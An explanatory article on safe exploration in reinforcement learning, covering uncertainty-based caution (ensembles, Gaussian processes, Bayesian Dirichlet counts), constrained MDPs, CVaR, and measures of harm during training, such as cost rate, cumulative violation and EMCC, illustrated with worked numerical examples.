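# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning guided by uncertainty estimates, and how it is measured

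## Why learning by trial is dangerous, and how uncertainty can make an agent cautious

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns by trying actions and observing what follows. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, then receives a number called the reward and enters a new state. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and learning consists of changing the policy to maximize the total reward over time. The agent isn't told which actions are correct, so it has to try some that turn out badly, and outside a simulator a bad action can break things. Safe exploration means keeping harm low while the agent is learning, as well as in the finished policy.

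*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) illustrates the problem with a rover that collects geological samples on Mars. The state is the rover's position, an action moves it to a neighbouring patch of ground, and the reward is the scientific value of what it finds there. At the start, the rover has no map of which patches are valuable or safe. It may miss the best samples if it stays on familiar ground, but wandering at random may tip it over.

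The simplest algorithms explore roughly at random. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability, epsilon, it picks one at random. With epsilon at 0.05, a thousand steps contain about fifty random actions, and the rule does nothing to exclude dangerous ones, such as driving off a cliff. Another classic method, R-max, treats every action the agent has rarely tried as if it gave the highest possible reward, so the agent seeks out whatever is unfamiliar.

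*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, devoted a section to safe exploration and helped popularize the term. Engineers at the time mostly relied on hard-coded rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Such rules work when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid. The paper also pointed out that more sophisticated exploration could do more harm than random exploration, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can get into worse situations than one that acts at random. Yet a little prior knowledge can often make exploration much safer. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

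### What "safe" can mean

Researchers use the word "safe" for goals of very different strictness. The least strict goal requires only that the final policy be safe. It allows any amount of damage during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real rover on Mars. A stricter goal is to have few harmful events during training. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, accept that an agent in an unknown environment will enter unsafe states early on, and try to make it learn from them fast enough that few more follow. The strictest goal is to have no harmful events at any step. Proofs for this goal still allow a small chance of failure. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their rover never enters an unsafe state, where the user picks the small number δ.

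The standard formal statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds to the reward *r* a separate number, the cost *c*, which records harm at a step and is often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. It also sets a cost budget *d*, the largest total cost per episode that a policy is allowed, an episode being one run of *T* steps from start to finish. The task is then to find the policy π that solves

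$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over chance, and this average can be low even when some episodes are disastrous. A policy that incurs a disastrous cost of 50 in one episode out of a hundred and no cost in the rest has an expected cost of 0.5, so it satisfies a budget of 1.

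The formula also constrains only the policy that solves it, not the policies the agent tries while learning. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require every policy the agent runs, from the first episode on, to keep its expected cost within the budget. Zhang and Guo set the budget to zero and end an episode at the first unsafe state. Murali and colleagues drop the sum and require a safety measure to stay above a threshold at every step. A claim that a method "satisfies the constraint" can mean any of these, and how harm is counted matters enough to need separate treatment.

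Vignola and colleagues point out that no policy can count as safe during learning without some assumption about how the environment behaves. They assume that a rough prior model is available with a known limit on its error, and that at least one policy would be safe in every environment within that limit. The Mars method needs a starting area that is known to be safe and a known bound on how sharply safety can change from one patch to the next. If a plain hides a sudden crevasse, the second assumption fails and the proof no longer covers the rover.

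### A risk, and uncertainty about the risk

To act cautiously, the agent needs to predict danger. Zhang and Guo train a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, to predict the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to an unsafe state. The agent ends the episode early when that probability passes a threshold. This estimated risk is a single number that doesn't reflect how much evidence it is based on.

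*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses weather forecasting to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best guess from hardly any data. The 50% reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world and remains even with more data. The doubt about the 20% is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. In another of the paper's examples, someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word.

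Epistemic uncertainty can be measured in several ways. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might be, and reweights each possibility by how well it predicted what the agent then saw. The spread of the resulting distribution, called the posterior, measures the uncertainty that remains. If the rover starts with every slipping probability equally plausible, then after one slip in ten crossings its estimate is 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.10. After a hundred slips in a thousand crossings, the estimate is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01. This method is exact but scales badly, because the agent cannot enumerate all the possibilities in a large environment.

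A Gaussian process applies the same idea to an unknown function, such as the steepness of the ground at every point of a map. The user chooses a kernel *k*, a formula for how closely the values at two points go together. For a new point *x*, measured points *X* and measurement noise of variance σₙ², the variance of the estimate is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,\big[k(X,X)+\sigma_n^2 I\big]^{-1} k(X,x).$$

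The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the measurements reduce it. The reduction is large near measured points and approaches zero far from them. The drawback is that computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data multiplies it by eight.

Neural networks handle larger problems, but a single network trained in the ordinary way gives probabilities without indicating how reliable they are. To estimate uncertainty, engineers can train several networks separately on the same task, forming an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer and may differ elsewhere. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ensembles as an approximate substitute for Gaussian processes that needs less computation and works reasonably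 well when exact calculation is infeasible. Dropout needs even less computation. It switches off a random part of one network's units during training, and in the variant that *When to ASK* (2026) describes, it continues to do so after training. The agent feeds in the same observation several times and uses the variance of the answers as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

### Five networks and a crash

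Suppose five networks in an ensemble predict the probability that an action ends in a crash as 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.40. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The designers have set a limit of 0.15 on the crash probability. An agent that compares the mean with the limit goes ahead. An agent that adds one standard deviation to the mean gets 0.25 and stops, which may mean braking, handing control to a more cautious policy or asking a person. If all five networks had predicted 0.10, the mean would be the same, but both agents would go ahead because the networks would not disagree.

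The arithmetic also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If a crash counts as 1 and no crash as 0, a crash probability of 0.10 gives a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Of this, 0.0225 (0.15 squared) is the variance between the networks, which is epistemic. The remaining 0.0675 is the average variance within each network's prediction, which is aleatoric. If all five networks had predicted 0.10, the total variance would still be 0.09, but all of it would be aleatoric. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses a similar split for agents that predict a whole distribution of future reward.

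A learning agent can usually postpone a decision or do something to learn more, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the source of its uncertainty then matters. This supports the second agent's choice to stop. They are replying to a common and reasonable Bayesian view that an agent that must decide now has no use for the source of its uncertainty. On that view, if the five networks are a fair sample of what the evidence allows, the chance of a crash is 0.10 and the spread adds nothing. The spread also matters because a learning agent will face the same choice many times. A hundred repetitions would bring either two or three crashes or about forty, depending on which network is right.

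A more serious worry is that the spread may measure the wrong thing. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that experts disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. If the evidence leaves only two possibilities, that an event is certain or that it is impossible, then uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement between the possibilities, and close to zero when defined by how many remain. Practical estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty do not separate them well either. The paper cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates, on the same inputs, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means an identical ordering.

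Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement within an ensemble can reflect how the networks were trained instead of what the data leave open. In one training regime, the networks all converge on the same answer, so their disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not change. In another, where the networks fit one fixed dataset exactly, the disagreement comes from their random starting values, and a training setting determines its size. So the lone 0.40 might be an artefact. The more dangerous error is the opposite one, in which five networks all output 0.02 for ground that none of them was trained on.

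### Looking at the worst cases

Adding a standard deviation is one form of pessimism, which means acting as if the worse plausible outcomes were true. Another common form uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. A policy with a low mean cost can have a high CVaR. Suppose ten episodes have costs of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 12. The mean cost is 2, but the CVaR is 8 for the worst fifth (the average of 4 and 12) and 12 for the worst tenth.

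Readers comparing papers need to check whether CVaR is applied to reward or cost, and how its parameter, usually written α, is defined. The bad cases lie in the low tail for reward and the high tail for cost. Some authors use α = 0.9 to mean the worst 90% of cases, while others use it to mean those beyond the 90th percentile, the worst 10%. For the ten episodes above, CVaR is 2.2 under the first definition, barely more than the mean, and 12 under the second.

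The kind of uncertainty CVaR measures depends on the cases it is computed over. The ten episodes differ by chance, so their CVaR measures aleatoric uncertainty. CVaR can also be computed over the five networks' crash probabilities, where its value for the worst two of the five is 0.215. An agent can use this value to guard against its own ignorance.

### Exploration seeks what caution avoids

Most research on exploration uses uncertainty to encourage an agent to try unfamiliar things, rather than to make it cautious. Under this principle, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, the agent adds a bonus to the reward of whatever is unfamiliar. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) refines the idea. Its agent weighs expected reward against epistemic uncertainty, and the less it has seen of an action, the more it values that action for the uncertainty alone. The paper evaluates the agent by regret, the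 total shortfall in value compared with the best possible policy, and proves that its regret is close to the smallest achievable. This is an excellent way to learn fast, but the calculation has no term for harm, so damage to a robot counts only as reward not earned.

A cautious agent adds the same standard deviation to the predicted danger, which can stop it from learning. The agent that stopped at 0.25 collects no data about the action it refused, so the five networks learn nothing new about it and the agent stops at 0.25 again the next time. If the true crash probability is 0.02, the agent has permanently given up everything that action could have led to. Gathering more experience elsewhere may not help. Young constructs a case in which all the data come from one region and a hidden fact matters only in another. No amount of data from the familiar region reduces the uncertainty about the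 unfamiliar one. A single observation in the unfamiliar region would remove that uncertainty completely, but a strictly cautious agent would never make it.

To learn safely, an agent must find places that are both informative and safe, which is possible only if safety in one place is evidence about safety nearby. Murali and colleagues give a rover two maps. The pessimistic map contains the patches that are safe even on the worst plausible reading of the data, and that the rover can reach and leave safely. The optimistic map contains every patch that might still turn out to be safe. The rover drives only on the pessimistic map, and heads for the patches on its edge where the estimate of safety is least certain. Measurements there show that more patches are safe, so the pessimistic map grows. On artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, this method found nearly three times as many safe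 patches as one based on Gaussian processes, without a safety violation. The rover had a large advantage in these tests because it knew exactly where each move would take it.

Vignola and colleagues do not assume that the agent knows how its actions change the state. Their agent samples several plausible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if it stays within the cost budget in all of them. The agent must also gather a minimum amount of information in each episode, so it explores only when the policy with the highest reward would provide too little. As the agent collects data, the models become more similar and it can try more policies. The theorem can require a very large number of models. Far fewer were enough in the experiments, but the theorem does not cover those runs.

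Raising Zhang and Guo's threshold lets the agent explore for longer before it cuts an episode short, but makes violations more likely. Lowering it does the reverse, and if the threshold is low enough, the agent never moves and so commits no violations. A count of violations therefore means little unless we also know how much the agent learned.

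## How harm during learning is counted

Two agents can do the same total harm during training but look very different depending on how researchers count it. Suppose Agent A and Agent B each train for 10 episodes of 100 steps. An unsafe step has a cost of 1, a safe step has a cost of 0, and the cost budget is 10 per episode. Agent A takes 10 unsafe steps in every episode, never two in a row. Agent B takes 50 unsafe steps in a row in each of the first two episodes and none after that. Both take 100 unsafe steps out of 1,000.

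| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Looks safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the final policy | 10 | 0 | B |
| Total cost | 100 | 100 | neither |
| Cost rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | neither |
| Largest episodic cost | 10 | 50 | A |
| Average overshoot, as a fraction of the budget | 0 | 0.8 | A |
| Longest unsafe run | 1 | 50 | A |

Which agent is safer depends on what an unsafe step represents. If it represents a motor running too hot, ten separate steps may do no damage while fifty in a row burn the motor out. But if each unsafe step is a collision with a pedestrian, Agent A has caused a hundred collisions and is still causing them.

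### The cost of the finished policy

The most common measure ignores training altogether. Researchers stop the learning, run the final policy for *E* test episodes and average the cost:

$$\hat{J}_c = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\sum_{t} c_t^{(i)} ,$$

where $c_t^{(i)}$ is the cost at step *t* of test episode *i*. This is the right number for someone who trains in a simulator and cares only about what happens afterwards. It contains no information about the damage done on the way.

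A method's share of unsafe steps can be much lower in testing than over the whole of training. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured both shares on six tasks, with five seeds each. In one task, a cart must keep a pole upright without letting it swing too fast. Recovery RL, a method that switches to a fallback policy when the estimated risk is high, had 0.10% unsafe steps in testing, against 12.89% for an ordinary algorithm that ignored safety. Over the whole of training, Recovery RL had 16.63% and the ordinary algorithm 20.01%. The 95% confidence intervals of the two training figures overlap, so it isn't clear that Recovery RL reduced harm during learning on this task.

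Another method in the same comparison, Feasible Actor-Critic, finished with 0.02% unsafe steps, which for most purposes is no different from Recovery RL's 0.10%. Over the whole of training, 2.07% of its steps were unsafe, an eighth of Recovery RL's share. Comparing only the final policies would miss this, the main difference between the two methods. Zhang and colleagues say they aim for a safe final policy rather than training without violations, and they publish both numbers.

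Discounting is a smaller complication. Many algorithms train a policy to limit a discounted cost, in which a cost *t* steps into the episode is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ slightly below 1. Papers usually report the undiscounted sum. With γ = 0.99, one of Agent B's 50-step unsafe runs has a discounted cost of 39.5 if it fills the first half of the episode and 23.9 if it fills the second half, but the undiscounted sum is 50 in both cases. A policy can therefore meet the limit it was trained on even though its reported cost exceeds that limit.

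### Totals and rates

The simplest measure of harm during learning is the total over all *T* training steps. When each unsafe step costs 1, this is the number of failures. Dividing it by *T* gives the cost rate:

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t , \qquad \rho = \frac{F}{T} .$$

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), introduced the cost rate along with Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They expected training to move from simulators into the real world, where unsafe steps do damage whether or not the final policy is good. Later papers on the same family of tasks have kept the measure. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports it next to the average cost per episode. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) instead uses the total accumulated cost, which it calls "cost regret", although regret usually means a shortfall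 from the best possible policy. It divides this total by that of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost.

The total and the rate can rank two methods in opposite orders when one trains for longer. A method with a cost rate of 0.02 over 2 million steps takes 40,000 unsafe steps. A method with a rate of 0.01 over 10 million steps takes 100,000, so it does two and a half times the harm despite its better rate. Such differences in training length are realistic. The pixel paper plots reference results from algorithms trained for 10 million steps on most tasks and 50 million on one.

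A rate also falls if training continues without new unsafe steps. If Agent B runs for another 90 episodes without one, its cost rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01, although the first hundred unsafe steps still happened. The total is therefore the better measure when each failure causes a loss, such as a broken gripper. The rate is more useful for comparing how carefully two agents behaved during training, provided they trained for about the same length of time.

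The cost rate over training doesn't show whether the agent was getting safer. In a task where a four-legged robot must run without breaking a speed limit, Zhang and colleagues found almost identical cost rates for three methods: 8.00%, 8.01% and 8.25%. Their final policies broke the limit on 12.73%, 27.17% and 15.10% of steps respectively. All three were worse at the end than on average over training, and the second method's final policy broke the limit more than twice as often as the first's.

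Both measures also depend on what counts as one failure and how large its cost is. Zhang and Guo, whose classifier predicts unsafe states, end an episode at the first unsafe state, so an episode can contain at most one failure. If an episode continues after an unsafe step, as in the example of Agents A and B, a single mistake can add 50 to the total. When the cost is either 0 or 1, brushing against an obstacle counts the same as driving into it at full speed. Some tasks instead use a cost that grows with how far the robot enters a forbidden area, so a total of 10 could come from ten deep intrusions or a hundred shallow ones.

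### The worst episode and the average overshoot

If the budget marks the level at which harm becomes unacceptable, a measure should distinguish episodes that stay under it from episodes that don't. The largest episodic cost is $\max_i C_i$, where $C_i$ is the cost of training episode *i*. It is 10 for Agent A and 50 for Agent B, but Agent B's figure would be 50 whether one of its ten episodes cost that much or all ten did. The maximum also tends to rise with longer training, since each new episode could exceed the previous maximum, so a largest cost of 50 in ten episodes is a very different result from the same figure in ten thousand.

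Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measure by how much the policy exceeds the budget on average over training. They call this the cumulative violation:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\!\big(\hat{C}(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt .$$

Here *d* is the budget, training runs from step $T_0$ to step $T_1$, and $\hat{C}(t)$ is the episodic cost when the policy is evaluated after *t* steps. Two of Agent B's ten episodes exceed the budget by 40 each, so its average excess is 8, which is 0.8 of the budget. Agent A meets its budget exactly in every episode and scores 0.

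Agent A's overshoot of zero needs the most careful interpretation, because a budget of 10 does not count the first ten unsafe steps in every episode, and Agent A has used all ten. The measure also cannot be computed for a budget of zero, because it divides by *d*. If $\hat{C}(t)$ is an average over several episodes, it can hide episodes that exceed the budget. With the benchmark's budget of 25, a policy whose episodes have costs of 0 and 50 equally often has an average of 25 and no overshoot.

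Still, the measure captures much that final results leave out. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds. In a task where a simulated humanoid must run below a speed limit, three of the four constrained methods they compared exceeded the budget during training, but all were within it at the end. P3O, which raises the penalty on cost when the agent breaks the limit, exceeded the budget by more than 100% on average in this task.

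P3O would also look best in a table of final results. It had the highest reward among policies within the budget in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, more than any other algorithm. On the easiest level, it also learned fastest, by a measure based on the area under the reward curve. But of the four methods compared at that level, it had the largest overshoot on all but one of the tasks where any of them exceeded the budget. P3O is therefore a reasonable choice for training in a simulator, but probably not on a real robot.

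On two of the benchmark's tasks, no method exceeded the budget, including the algorithm that ignores safety, so zero overshoot on those tasks is not evidence of caution.

### How long the agent stays in danger

None of these measures looks at the order of steps within an episode. Agent A's ten unsafe steps would cost the same if they came all at once. A measure introduced in 2024, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), is meant to separate brief lapses from long ones. The first step is to mark every training step as safe or unsafe. The second is to find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, $L_i$. The average of these over *N* episodes is

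$$\text{EMCC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i .$$

For Agent A, every $L_i$ is 1, so EMCC is 1. For Agent B, $L_i$ is 50 in two episodes and 0 in eight, so EMCC is 10. The two agents have the same cost rate, but Agent B's EMCC is ten times as high.

Like the cost rate, an average over all of training lets later safe episodes dilute early disasters, so EMCC has a separate value for each third of training. Ten episodes don't divide evenly, so we use the first three, the next three and the last four. Agent B's values are then 33.3, 0 and 0, and Agent A's are 1, 1 and 1. Agent B was much worse than Agent A in the first third and slightly better after that, which no single number in the table shows.

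EMCC also has a form based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the longest unsafe runs only over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. Over the worst fifth, this average is 50 for Agent B and still 1 for Agent A. The CVaR form is useful when long unsafe runs are rare. If Agent B had trained for 100 episodes with the same two 50-step unsafe runs, its plain EMCC would be 1, the same as Agent A's, but its CVaR over the worst fiftieth would still be 50.

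EMCC is based on the assumption that harm builds up while an agent stays in danger, or that a long run of unsafe steps shows the agent cannot find its way out. This is plausible for a robot that gets stuck in a hazardous area, but it's a bad assumption for collisions, where one step can do all the damage. An agent that crashes and ends the episode at once has a longest unsafe run of 1, the same as an agent that brushes a wall for one step. Two unsafe runs of 20 steps with one safe step between them count as 20, although they are hardly different from a run of 40.

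EMCC also depends on how often the agent acts. In the CRAX benchmark, a simple ball-shaped robot acts every 0.008 seconds and a four-legged one every 0.05 seconds. One second inside a hazard is 125 consecutive unsafe steps for the first and 20 for the second. Algorithms tested on the same robot can be compared directly, but comparing results across robots requires converting steps into seconds. Total cost has the same problem when cost accrues at each step.

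### What the harm paid for

An agent that never moves does well on all of these measures, so researchers need to set harm against what the agent learned. One way is to plot the best reward reached so far against the total cost so far. If episode *i* earned reward $R_i$, then after *k* episodes the point on the curve is

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i ,\;\; \max_{i\le k} R_i\Big).$$

The curve plots reward against total cost, so it shows how much reward the agent had achieved for a given amount of harm and how much harm it took to reach a given reward. In the example, Agent A has had five episodes to learn by the time its total cost reaches 50, while Agent B has had one. Both have had ten by the time their total cost reaches 100, but eight of Agent B's episodes added nothing to the cost.

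*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses such curves to evaluate Marvel, a method that first learns a policy from a fixed dataset and then improves it by trial. The paper reports that Marvel reached the highest reward for a given total cost and incurred the least cost for a given reward. This comparison is close to what a user of safe exploration wants to know, but it has two problems.

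The first problem is that the best reward may come from a policy that breaks the budget. In one task, with a cost budget of 20, an agent trained from scratch had a reward of 1,055.9 and a cost of 75.4 after 100 updates. After 500 updates it had learned to stay within the budget, with a reward of 315.2 and a cost of 5.6. Marvel ended with almost the same results, a reward of 306.6 and a cost of 5.5. Under the definition above, the agent trained from scratch would keep its score of over 1,000 for the rest of training, even though the policy that earned it would not be allowed in practice. Counting only rewards from episodes within the budget would fix this.

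The second problem is that the total counts only harm from the agent's own interactions during training, and leaves out harm done when others collected the dataset. Chen and colleagues mixed a public dataset with data from a random policy, and they note that the data contain unsafe actions. Leaving out the earlier harm makes sense if the dataset already exists, but if someone would first have to collect it on a real robot, the comparison with an agent that starts from nothing unfairly favors Marvel.

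### An average limit leaves single episodes free

Most theorems about safe exploration limit the expected cost, which is an average over possible episodes, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. Vignola and colleagues' agent accepts a policy only if it meets the budget, *d*, in every sampled model of the environment. They write that this condition is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most *d*", where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

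Imagine a fixed policy that, with probability 0.2, has an episode like Agent B's worst ones, with 50 unsafe steps, and otherwise has none. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so it satisfies a budget of 10, though a fifth of its episodes cost five times that. This is in fact the worst case. For any cost that cannot be negative, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a} ,$$

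so an expected cost of at most 10 means that at most 20% of episodes can cost 50 or more. A bound on the average does limit how often episodes go badly wrong, but not by much unless the budget is small. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, the same inequality says that at most 1% of episodes contain any unsafe step at all. With a budget of exactly zero, the difference between the average and the single episode disappears, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero.

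Zhang and colleagues argue that setting the budget near zero works badly in practice. When an episode has thousands of steps, a tiny budget is easy to break and the episode's total gives little indication of which action was at fault, so the agent often either stops improving or goes over the budget anyway. They prefer to limit the predicted future cost from every state the agent visits. This gives the algorithm a more precise signal and rules out policies that compensate for a dangerous state with many safe ones. However, the limit still applies to an expected cost, which a neural network has to estimate. Even with their method, 0.63% of test steps on the speed-limit task were unsafe.

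The theorem by Vignola and colleagues also involves a second probability, which is over the randomness of learning and of the sampled models. The theorem's guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is a small number that the user chooses. With δ = 0.01, at least 98% of training runs use, in every episode, a policy whose expected cost is within the budget. An individual episode in such a run can still exceed the budget. The guarantee for the Mars rover in the previous section is stricter, because it covers every step and not only the average.

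The expected cost can't be observed, so Vignola and colleagues estimate it by averaging over a limited number of separate test trajectories at each training episode. If a policy fails in a fifth of its episodes, a test of five episodes has a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of containing no failures, giving an estimated cost of zero.

### What an absence of accidents shows

The rarer the event, the less a clean record means. Suppose that a fixed policy causes a catastrophe with the same unknown probability *p* in every episode, independently of the others. The probability of no catastrophe in *n* episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the values of *p* that a clean record makes implausible, we set this equal to 5% and solve:

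$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If the probability *p* of a catastrophe in each episode were larger than about 3/*n*, a run of *n* episodes would have no catastrophes less than 5% of the time. After 100 episodes without a catastrophe, the probability could still be 3% per episode, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. Supporting a claim of less than one catastrophe in a million episodes would take about 3 million episodes without one. Researchers can run that many in a simulator but not on a laboratory robot, and the simulated result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of whatever causes the catastrophe.

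Even this bound is too optimistic for most training records, because it assumes independent trials under a fixed policy. Steps within an episode are not independent, since a robot that is safe at one step is usually safe at the next. A thousand safe steps may therefore be closer to one trial than to a thousand. More importantly, an agent's policy changes as it learns. A hundred episodes without harm early in training are evidence about policies the agent no longer uses. If its uncertainty estimates have just fallen enough for it to try something new, its next episode may have little in common with those earlier ones.

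Researchers can avoid the second problem by freezing the final policy and testing it repeatedly. Tomilin and colleagues average the final results over 128 test episodes. If none of those episodes contained a catastrophe, the bound for that one policy would be about 2.3%. This bound doesn't apply to policies from other training runs, because the independent trials there are the seeds. Ten seeds without a catastrophe are compatible with up to 26% of training runs going wrong, and five with up to 45%. (These figures come from the exact formula, because the approximation 3/*n* is too rough for so few seeds.) Adding more test episodes per seed doesn't lower these limits.

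Rare catastrophes also distort averages. A catastrophe that has a cost of 10,000 and happens once in 10,000 episodes adds 1 to the expected cost per episode. An experiment of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of not containing it, in which case the measured average will be 1 too low and nothing in the data will show the error. Counting near misses takes fewer trials because they are more frequent, but it helps only if they have the same causes as catastrophes. For example, an agent that has learned to keep its distance from walls will have few near misses with them, but this is not evidence that it will avoid falling down a staircase.

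## A Bayesian agent that computes its own risk in a small world

An exact Bayesian agent must track every state it might enter, so it's practical only in small worlds. But in a small world, a reader can check the agent's caution by hand. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple and complete example. They first presented the method at a 2022 workshop, in *Risk-Aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration*, and published it at the AAAI conference in 2024.

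In the main experiment, an agent must cross a narrow bridge on a slippery grid of 400 squares. Two learners share control. The first uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. The second estimates how dangerous each action is and removes the riskiest ones from the first learner's options.

### Counting where each action leads

For each action in each state, the second learner keeps a count αⱼ for every state *j* that might come next. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities. If α₀ is the sum of the counts, the mean and variance of the probability of moving to state *j* are

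$$\bar p_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_j) = \frac{\bar p_j\,(1-\bar p_j)}{\alpha_0+1}.$$

The user chooses the starting counts, which are the prior. The Bayesian update consists only of adding 1 to αⱼ each time the action leads to state *j*. Suppose the counts for "move right" are 12 for the square on the right and 1 for each of four other outcomes. The estimated probability of slipping downwards is then 1/16, or 6.25%. After one downward slip, it rises to 2/17, or 11.8%. Most work in Bayesian reinforcement learning uses this model, according to *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

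### From counts to risk

The learner next estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within *m* steps, where *m* is 2 or 3 in the experiments. It works backwards. With no steps left, the risk *h* is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one. For each additional step, the risk of taking action *a* in a safe state *s* is

$$\bar h_{n+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar h_n(s'), \qquad \bar h_n(s') = \min_{b}\bar h_n(s',b),$$

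with the risk of any unsafe state fixed at 1. The minimum means that after this one action, the agent is assumed to do whatever currently seems safest. Mitta and colleagues compare this to a novice helicopter pilot who lifts off slightly and lands again at once.

The real agent may take another risk on its next step, so a limit on this quantity doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode. The shortest crossing of the bridge takes 22 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of ending in an unsafe square, about 20% of crossings would fail.

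A short horizon keeps the computation manageable. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined exploration as safe if the agent can still get back. They proved that restricting exploration to the set of policies guaranteed safe in this sense is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in general. Looking two steps ahead is much easier, but the agent can miss a dead end three steps away.

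The learner also estimates the variance of its belief about the risk. It asks how much the risk would change if each transition probability were slightly different, and combines the answers with the uncertainty about those probabilities:

$$V_m(s,a) = \sum_{(s',b)} \nabla_{s',b}^{\top}\,\Sigma_{s',b}\,\nabla_{s',b}.$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the Dirichlet distribution for action *b* in state *s′*, and ∇ lists the derivatives of the risk with respect to the corresponding transition probabilities.

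The last step combines the mean and the variance into a cautious estimate Φ. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance, implies that the risk is at most

$$\Phi = \bar h_m(s,a) + \sqrt{V_m(s,a)\,\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

with probability at least *q*. The agent may take an action only if Φ is no higher than a limit Φₘₐₓ. At *q* = 0.5 this adds one standard deviation to the mean, and at *q* = 0.9 it adds three. The rule resembles the one for the five networks with the crash estimates, except that the spread comes from counts instead of disagreement within an ensemble.

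The required confidence *q* starts high and falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state. The agent chooses randomly among the allowed actions, favouring those with higher expected reward. If no action meets the limit, it enters a "safety mode" and takes the action with the lowest mean risk, however high that is.

### Four trials against forty

Suppose an agent can take two actions, A and B, and each leads either to a fall or to safety. It has tried A 4 times and fallen once, and it has tried B 40 times and fallen 10 times. The prior counts are 1 for a fall and 3 for safety, the limit is 0.33, and *q* is 0.5. With a horizon of one step, the risk is the probability of a fall.

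| | Action A | Action B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls in trials | 1 in 4 | 10 in 40 |
| Counts after the update (fall, safe) | 2, 6 | 11, 33 |
| Mean risk | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.144 | 0.065 |
| Cautious estimate Φ | 0.394 | 0.315 |
| Decision | refuse | allow |

The agent refuses A because its estimate for A rests on only eight counts and is more uncertain than its estimate for the other action, which rests on forty-four. An agent that looked only at the mean would allow both actions.

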